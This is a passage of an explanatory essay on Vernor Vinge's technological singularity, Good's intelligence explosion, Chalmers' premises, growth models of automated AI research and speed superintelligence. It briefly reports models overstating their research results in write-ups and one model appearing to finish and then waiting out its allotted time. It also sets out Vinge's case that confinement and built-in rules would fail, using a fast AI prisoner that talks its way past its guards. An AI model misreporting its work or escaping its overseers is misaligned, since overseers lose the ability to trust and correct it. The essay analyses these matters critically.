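# Vernor Vinge's intelligence explosion, and whether a civilisation of AIs would be outside human control

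## What Vinge claimed

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "the technological singularity" to mean a transition in which minds more intelligent than people take over the work of making progress. He expected it in the first third of the twenty-first century. He thought it would happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that people could neither foresee nor control what came after it. He first published the idea in a magazine column in 1983 and developed it at length in a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium. The paper spread widely online and helped make "the singularity" a common phrase in debates about artificial intelligence.

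Vinge (1944–2024) received his doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full time. By then he had been publishing fiction for thirty-five years. His novella *True Names* (1981) was one of the first stories about what other writers would soon call cyberspace, and three of his novels won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize. His fiction is relevant to his argument because his earliest evidence for a singularity was a difficulty that he and other novelists had run into while writing.

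### The 1983 column

Vinge said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His column of about 900 words followed in the American magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints its key passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed the prospect already haunted a number of science-fiction writers. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to make sense to readers.

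In that passage, Vinge predicts that smarter minds will arrive soon and claims that nobody can foresee what follows, but he says very little to connect the two. He offered a connection in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the same dictionary quotes. He said that once the creative impetus no longer comes from people, the result is in some sense unknowable to them.

### What he took from von Neumann and Good

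Ten years after the column, Vinge looked for precursors and quoted two at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory, and the British statistician I. J. Good.

Von Neumann left no text on the subject. The remark comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing people's lives. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing in a single sentence, so the word "singularity" may be either man's. The sentence follows a worry of von Neumann's that people might one day stop caring about abstract science, and it contains nothing about thinking machines.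 Vinge noticed this and commented that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge added that progress would become unmanageable because technology would produce something smarter than its makers. Without that, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which Vinge dates to 1965, opens with the statement that man's survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence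 in which each generation of AIs builds a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Popular quotations sometimes omit this proviso. For example, the page of Good's sayings at organism.earth ends the quotation just before it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

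Vinge accepted Good's account of the runaway but disputed his proviso, writing that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He argued that people could no more expect to use such a machine as their tool than "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees" can use people as theirs. His argument relies heavily on this comparison, but rabbits did not make people, while engineers who build a machine have at least some say in its goals. Vinge conceded as much later in the same paper, writing that "we are the initiators" and are free to set the starting conditions. He then partly withdrew the concession by comparing this to starting an avalanche, where nobody can be sure which nudge is the right one.

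### Four routes and a date

Superhuman intelligence means an ability to solve problems that exceeds the best humans' across nearly all kinds of thinking. Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce it:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity;
- connections between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
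- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge took the variety of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them would succeed. This reason is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware progress would delay all three.

Vinge favoured a different route to superhuman intelligence over AI, which was to amplify human intelligence through work on networks and interfaces. He called this intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He had hoped it would also be safer, but ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite, and Vinge added that people carry millions of years of evolutionary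 baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly.

Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for spending the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left. He thought machine minds would also need software that would probably take many false starts to write, so they would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

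Nobody knew how much computing power the brain has, and Vinge reported a wide range of estimates from a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue it. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see that period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of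 progress.

Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) returned to the possibility of failure in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggesting a half-joking law by which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on. Every tenfold gain in hardware would then produce the same fixed gain in software, so exponential growth in chips would yield only steady growth in what they can do. He called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely future that does not involve a catastrophe first. He also separated a soft takeoff, which takes years or longer, from a hard takeoff, which takes hours to months and which he thought might take less than 100 hours. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

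Of the four routes, AI is the one that bears on whether people could lose control to machines, and discussing it requires some terms that Vinge's paper doesn't use. A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings that no programmer writes by hand. *Training* is the long, intensive computation that repeatedly adjusts those settings until the model does well on examples and tasks. *Running* a model means using the finished settings to produce an answer or an action, and each use takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and choosing each step based on the previous results. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, and a company that has trained a model once can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

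### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge argued that smarter machines would speed up progress itself, and he compared this with the history of life. Animals can adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Natural selection tests a new trait through the survival or death of the creatures that carry it. Humans can imagine the results of an action and discard bad ideas before trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines would run the same kind of mental test much faster still. Vinge concluded that people were entering a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

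The two steps Vinge compares are different in kind. When humans began to imagine consequences, they could test ideas in their heads instead of in the world. The machines he describes also test ideas internally, only faster. That extra speed could still transform the world, but the size of the first step is no evidence for the size of the second.

Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind that is better than ours in kind as well as speed. He illustrated the weak form with a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and talks its way out. To show that speed alone does not produce the strong form, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to one human insight. He allowed that the result might be different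 if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

The dog example counts against the view that speed is always enough, but it does less to show that anything could stand above humans as humans stand above dogs. Someone could accept it and still believe that people, with language, mathematics and writing, can solve any problem given enough time, in which case a fast human-level mind would need only patience. Vinge disagreed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that they could copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the world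 after the singularity.

In present-day AI, the distinction is roughly between running a model and training one. Faster hardware makes a trained model think faster, and more hardware lets more copies run. A qualitatively better mind would usually require a new round of training.

### Six separate claims

Vinge usually presented his conclusion as one event, but it contains at least six claims, and his support for them is very uneven.

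The argument for runaway improvement is Good's. Vinge added that there "seems no reason" why faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Not seeing an obstacle is weak support for this claim, especially since Vinge names one a few pages later, the difficulty of automating hardware design. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he made the more modest claim that it is "only a small leap" from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones, which falls short of predicting an explosion. He wrote in 1993 that he had only analogies to offer for what would happen a month or a day after the first superhuman machine appeared.

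Vinge used the comparison with natural selection to argue that speed matters, but he did not argue for any particular speed. The factor of a million in the story of the prisoner is a number he chose as an example.

**Aggregate intelligence** is what a group of minds can achieve together, which depends on their number, ability and coordination. Vinge's examples mostly involve human minds. He thought that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of USENET, an early network of discussion groups where administrators helped one another. In the 2005 talk he said that humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. He made no argument in the 1993 paper about an AI civilisation, meaning a large population of AIs that work, trade and communicate mostly with one another.

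In the line about rabbits, Vinge assumed that the machines would have purposes of their own, but he never argued that those purposes would clash with human ones. He imagined some human-equivalent machines with a one-sided "dedication" that would put a person of his own day in a mental hospital, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. But he also wrote that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one whose mind grew out of "fang and talon". He was fond of a rule he remembered from Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He reported that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is so hard to say what the superior party would gain.

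**Unpredictability.** Vinge mostly asserted, rather than argued, that the future beyond the singularity is unpredictable. He called it "impenetrable" in 1983 and "completely unknowable" in 1995, but by 2005 only less knowable and predictable than what came before. He could defend only the later wording, because his own paper makes predictions about the world after the singularity, including that minds will merge. His direct evidence was that novelists felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. This is evidence about the limits of writing fiction, which may differ from the limits of prediction in general.

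**Loss of control.** Human control here means people's ability to notice where AIs are taking events and to change that course if they want to. To argue that people would lose this ability, Vinge went through the ways they might hope to keep it. In his view, a ban on the machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. Physical confinement would fail because the machine would think too fast for the people guarding it. Rules built into its mind would also fail, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

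None of these steps requires strong superhumanity or a runaway. In Vinge's argument, rivalry among people undermines bans and built-in rules, while the speed of AIs undermines confinement. If the steps are sound, they apply to AIs that are only fast and very useful, even if no machine ever designs a better one. Vinge did not draw that conclusion. He called the intellectual runaway the essence of the singularity and treated the loss of control as something that came with it.

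## How an intelligence explosion would work

Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and added little to it, so most of the detail comes from later writers. They describe recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AIs do AI research, the research yields better AIs, and the better AIs do more research. A model could write the training code for its successor, much as a human engineer would, and its makers could then switch off the older model. The loop therefore doesn't require any AI to modify itself.

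The loop can run through hardware or through software. Better chips need new factories, which take years to build, but a company can use better software, such as a cheaper training method or a better set of practice problems, almost as soon as somebody finds it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on a loop that runs through software alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate their own research. They count progress as an intelligence explosion only if advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less.

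Engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Chips improved quickly but steadily through this loop, because people still did much of the work in every round. An explosion also requires that AIs do nearly all of the work and that each round come faster than the one before.

### The step from AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

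1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers used "defeaters" to mean anything that stops a system from using its abilities, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

His case for the second premise rests on what he called an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in software is not obviously extendible, since a more faithful copy of the same brain is no cleverer. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's models all come from machine learning, so the second premise fits them well. But someone could accept the first two premises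 and still expect AI to pass the human level through progress no more dramatic than that of the past few years.

The third premise, which produces the explosion, depends on a further assumption that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it fails, each generation can improve on the last forever without causing an explosion. Chalmers imagined a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, those gains would compound to only about 21% above the starting point.

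Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, but he still leaned towards the thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. This is decent evidence that returns are high around the human level, but it isn't evidence about the tenth generation of machines, because earlier generations will have found the easy improvements by then.

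There is also no agreed scale for intelligence, and a thesis about proportions can be true on one scale and false on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers suggested leaving intelligence out of the argument, which needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and other abilities that rise with it. This version is easier to test, but its conclusion is narrower. Runaway growth in programming skill would matter to human control only to the extent that it also increased abilities such as planning, persuasion or weapons design, and Chalmers regarded the strength of those connections as an open question.

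### A growth model

Economists who study innovation have a formula that replaces intelligence with something easier to measure. Let S be the level of AI software, for instance how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of S is

g = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers double the growth rate, while below 1 they partly get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as the software gets better.

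While people do the research, L rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once research is fully automated, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

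The formula also gives the pace. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ set to 1, that gives:

| r | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one | Length of the tenth doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 4.8 |

At r = 0.8, AIs still improve AIs and the software keeps getting better, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them together take at most about nine times as long as the first. Taken literally, this means infinite progress by a fixed date. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula breaks down before then, since hardware has a top speed and researchers must solve some problems in sequence. They also accept that r must eventually fall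 below 1 as software approaches physical limits. So even on the optimistic numbers, the practical question is how long r stays above 1.

Their supplement uses the same model and the same definition of r, with different letters. It puts λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to halve the computation needed for training. Progress would then be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. At that speed, if a parliament spent a year on a law, AI would advance as much in that year as it would in ten years at today's pace.

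The 17-month estimate is sensitive to the value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but the same paper lists duplicated effort among the reasons to expect a smaller gain. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months. The 17-month estimate could also be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace, while the same paper estimates that full automation would immediately give a company far more researchers than it has now.

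### Where the estimates of r come from

Chan and colleagues took their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their stand-in for research effort, in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

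Ho and Whitfill caution against relying heavily on these numbers. A count of language-model papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connection, an important component of modern language models that owes a great deal to computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, with no detailed record of how it changed over time. Economists designed the formula for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that number many times within a few years. The formula also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a sudden, very large increase in researchers would finish the work almost immediately, before any experiment had time to run.

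Chan and colleagues add a reason to think the estimates are too high. Over the period the estimates cover, companies were also buying far more computing power, and some software advances pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings big gains only when training is large. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to hardware. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that engineers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools.

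My main difficulty with the model concerns what it counts.

On the simplest reading, a rise in S lets a company run more AI researchers of the same quality, which is a population explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. To also cover smarter AIs, Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in ability is equivalent to a proportionate gain in numbers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill observe that endless copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's barely coherent model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. Vinge made the same point with his example of a fast-thinking dog. So even if researchers firmly established that r is above 1, the loop might lead only to a great many capable workers and not to strong superhumanity.

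### Compute and the other frictions

The tenfold forecast is weakest in its treatment of compute, the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. An explosion through software alone would multiply the researchers while the chips for their experiments stayed roughly the same. In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill estimate from leading companies' spending that about two thirds of their research effort comes from compute and one third from people. If AIs multiply only the labour, r falls to a third of its value, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, well under the threshold.

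They also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget instead of counts of papers. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, even before the correction for fixed compute. Chan and colleagues use the uncorrected range for their headline result, on the condition that "no other bottlenecks" emerge, and discuss compute separately. The 17-month figure is therefore for a scenario in which a shortage of chips for experiments does not hold research back.

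The correction is uncertain because it assumes that more labour always helps, though less than it would with more compute. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, additional researchers would add nothing without additional chips, and no value of r would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues interpret the results to mean that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they must. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, but a small test can miss what matters at full scale.

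Even if compute limits how much software progress can speed up, the limit might be high. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which labour is a poor substitute for compute. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That would rule out unlimited acceleration but leave room for the tenfold speed-up. Ho and Whitfill want to settle the matter with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they invent.

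Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves. Biology suits it less, because experiments on living things are slow and noisy. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI that improved itself inside a sealed data centre would get better at its own tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. If that is right, the loop could produce runaway progress in programming while other abilities still depended on experience in the outside world. Chalmers had left open the possibility of such a gap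 between abilities.

Some tasks may be hard to automate, and those would then limit the speed of the whole job. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AIs did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the job would go only ten times faster. Anthropic already has a mild case of this problem, because its models produce so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research still produces an explosion, but they know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

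The last friction is training time, since a large run can take three months or more. Based on the numbers in Chan and colleagues' supplement, the third doubling of software would take about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, so the forecast soon requires software to double several times within a single run. Engineers can partly avoid this by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, and better methods would shorten the runs themselves. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

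### How much AI research AIs already do

Anthropic estimates that AIs completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact number. The figure also measures the share of work AIs did, not how much faster research went. If AIs did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AIs also help with the rest, so the real gain is probably larger, but it appears to be modest so far. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

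OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Because compute is scarce, this suggests that the researchers value the agents highly, though the company still describes humans as central to the work.

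These are mostly measures of engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, where outside tests have found the models weakest. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. The human method makes a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper that introduced it, and they could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully matching the method, but they already knew of it, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability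 to invent.

One test against one human method is weak evidence, and a company could run thousands of attempts and keep the best. But a second small study supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on research questions that human scientists had already answered but not yet published. The agents managed the engineering, but the scientists rejected both papers they produced. The agents showed poor judgement and were bad at abandoning approaches that were not working.

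Any such finding can go out of date within months. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by the middle of 2028 AIs could handle projects that take an expert several months. METR, the nonprofit that maintains this measure, is finding it harder to apply. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. So the evidence supports the view that AI is rapidly taking over more of the work of improving AI, but that this work still relies on human judgement. It does not yet show that progress has become self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, also conclude that the gains from automation have not reached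 the level that would trigger one.

### Klainerman's objection

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that humans will ever become unnecessary to AI progress in the way Vinge imagined. He grants that AIs can improve themselves in limited ways. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that score well on tests. But people chose each system's goal and built the framework in which it searches. Great advances in science replace the framework, and Klainerman asks what "loss function" (the numerical target used in training) could have led a machine to calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. He thinks those who predict an explosion must explain how optimisation could produce new concepts, and keep producing them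 ever faster.

He compares the task with making life in the laboratory. Chemists have produced many of the parts of a cell but have not made those parts sustain one another. He argues that systems that each improve one component likewise fall well short of a self-sustaining process.

Mathematics is the hardest case for Klainerman. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October it released hundreds of further results. Klainerman replied that month that proving theorems is not the creative core of mathematics. He thinks AI has so far done the kind of work done by Niels Abel, the Norwegian mathematician who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, and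 his ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman also thinks the Navier–Stokes solution teaches us little about real fluids.

The results extend well beyond fluid flow. By Klainerman's own count, AI-generated work had taken on four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within about a month. These are famous open questions, including the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. He accepts that many of the announced results are correct, and those are hard to dismiss as routine work. But they do not refute him, because people had already posed the questions and developed the concepts that the AI used. A better test would be whether an AI can introduce a concept that mathematicians then find indispensable.

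Klainerman's argument proves less than he wants, though. Natural selection is an optimisation process that has no foresight and did not select for anything like calculus, yet it produced the people who invented calculus. Chalmers used evolution in this way to argue that human-level AI is possible, and the same reasoning applies to the ability to form concepts. Klainerman could reply that the mind involves more than its physical workings, and his essay leans that way, but his objection would then rest on a disputed view of the mind rather than on the limits of optimisation.

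AI research is also an easier target than physics. It has something close to the loss function that he asks for, since a better training method reaches the same standard with less computation. A new framework for AI would show up as a drop in the computation needed, even if nobody had asked for it. It is less clear whether AIs can find one. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People contributed deep changes, including a new training algorithm called Muon that cut the time by 21%, while only four recent improvements are labelled as having had help from AI. Together with Epoch AI's test, this suggests that Klainerman is right about the models of 2026, but for a reason that may not be permanent.

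His objection also fits the growth model. The historical estimates of r come from years in which people supplied both the new frameworks and the improvements within them. If AIs could supply only the improvements, inventing frameworks would be one of the hard-to-automate tasks. Progress would speed up until the improvements within existing frameworks ran out, then stall until people invented new ones.

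### How Vinge thought the runaway might fail

In 1993, Vinge allowed that hardware progress might level off, which would be the problem of stubborn tasks applied to chip design. Such a levelling off has not shown up in AI. MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation used in notable training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, although some of that growth comes from companies buying more chips rather than from better chips.

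In Vinge's fullest account of how the singularity could fail to happen, the cause is software. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to make use of the hardware they have. Large projects fail so badly that their backers abandon them, and automated systems make mistakes that people would not. Vinge noted that a human air traffic controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at the same moment. Customers then stop buying faster chips because nobody can use the extra speed, so manufacturers slow down, as does the research that depends on better computers. Hardware progress ends without reaching a physical barrier, and by 2040 the singularity has still not happened.

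This is Good's loop in reverse, with each failure removing the support for the next advance. Vinge did not think this was likely, but he listed the symptoms so that people could watch for them. On the whole, they have not appeared. The first symptom was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers, but Chan and colleagues report that AIs wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026.

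In both of Vinge's accounts, the runaway fails because machines never become intelligent enough to start it. The growth model allows for a different failure, in which AIs take over all AI research but r is still below 1. The world would then have very many AIs as able as the best human researchers. Each generation would be better than the last but would take longer to arrive.

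## What faster thinking alone would change

If AIs became as capable as a good human professional and then improved only in speed, as faster hardware kept shortening the time they need to think, they would have what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. This requires no intelligence explosion. How much it would change depends on the speed ratio, meaning how many times faster an AI thinks than a human doing the same work, and on how much of the work is thinking.

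### The prisoner and the slow guards

Vinge's prisoner is the extreme case, because it thinks a million times faster than its guards. It has only a limited data link to the outside, and a few years of its own time to think of some "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free. It is no cleverer than the guards, but it has far more time to think between events.

To find out how much time, multiply the outside time by the speed ratio:

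| Speed ratio | One outside minute | One outside hour | One outside week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 10 weeks |
| 50 | 50 minutes | 2 days | about a year |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 6 weeks | 19 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2 years | 114 years | 19,000 years |

The table slightly understates the advantage, because an AI doesn't sleep or take weekends off. At a ratio of 50, one outside week contains 8,400 hours of thought. An employee who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to put in that many.

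The guards' slowness also holds the prisoner back. A guard takes about two minutes to read a page, which is almost four years for a prisoner who thinks a million times faster. If the escape took a month of correspondence, the prisoner would live through 82,000 years. Thinking faster lets the prisoner prepare each message with great care, but the prisoner still can't exchange more messages than the guards have time to read.

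Vinge doubted that a merely fast mind would last that long. He guessed that it would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and three weeks is about 57,000 years for the prisoner. In a later passage about immortality, he suggested that any mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, or little more than a day of outside time for the prisoner. On either guess, guards who took a month over every decision would outlast their prisoner. Engineers could avoid this by pausing the AI between messages, or by starting a fresh copy with the old one's notes. The problem hardly arises at a ratio of 50, since 3,000 years of thought would take 60 years of outside time.

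Current models also differ in how well they use extra time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime* that a language model has no internal clock and has to infer from context how long it has been working. They told agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks, from about a minute to 60 hours. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 worked only about twice as long, because it mostly stopped when it judged the task finished. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the model appeared to finish and then deliberately waited until the time was up. Giving a model a year to think therefore yields less than a year of thought, at least on tasks with a natural end. Fable followed the requested times much more closely on open-ended work, where there was always something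 left to improve.

### A speed explosion without an intelligence explosion

A speed explosion is a runaway increase in how fast machines think, but not in how well they think. Chalmers treated it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, so that either could happen without the other. By his definitions, speeding up a mind without otherwise changing it does not make it more intelligent.

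OpenAI now sells speed as a separate product. Its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed. The model is the same one other customers use, but it runs on Cerebras chips. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, says the extra speed does not reduce quality. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar option, with up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price.

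Although speed and intelligence are logically independent, a model that thinks faster can consider more possibilities before a deadline, and so give a better answer. A faster mind can therefore look cleverer, up to the limit of what the slower mind could have worked out with unlimited time. Vinge made a similar point in 1998 about uploads, which are software copies of human brains. He thought people running as sped-up uploads would not become much greater within themselves, but would still be a form of superhumanity to the outside world.

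The standard argument for a speed explosion starts from the regular doubling of computer speed. Chalmers credited the argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, but the version that most people quote comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AIs as able as those engineers take over. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total time in years is

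T = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

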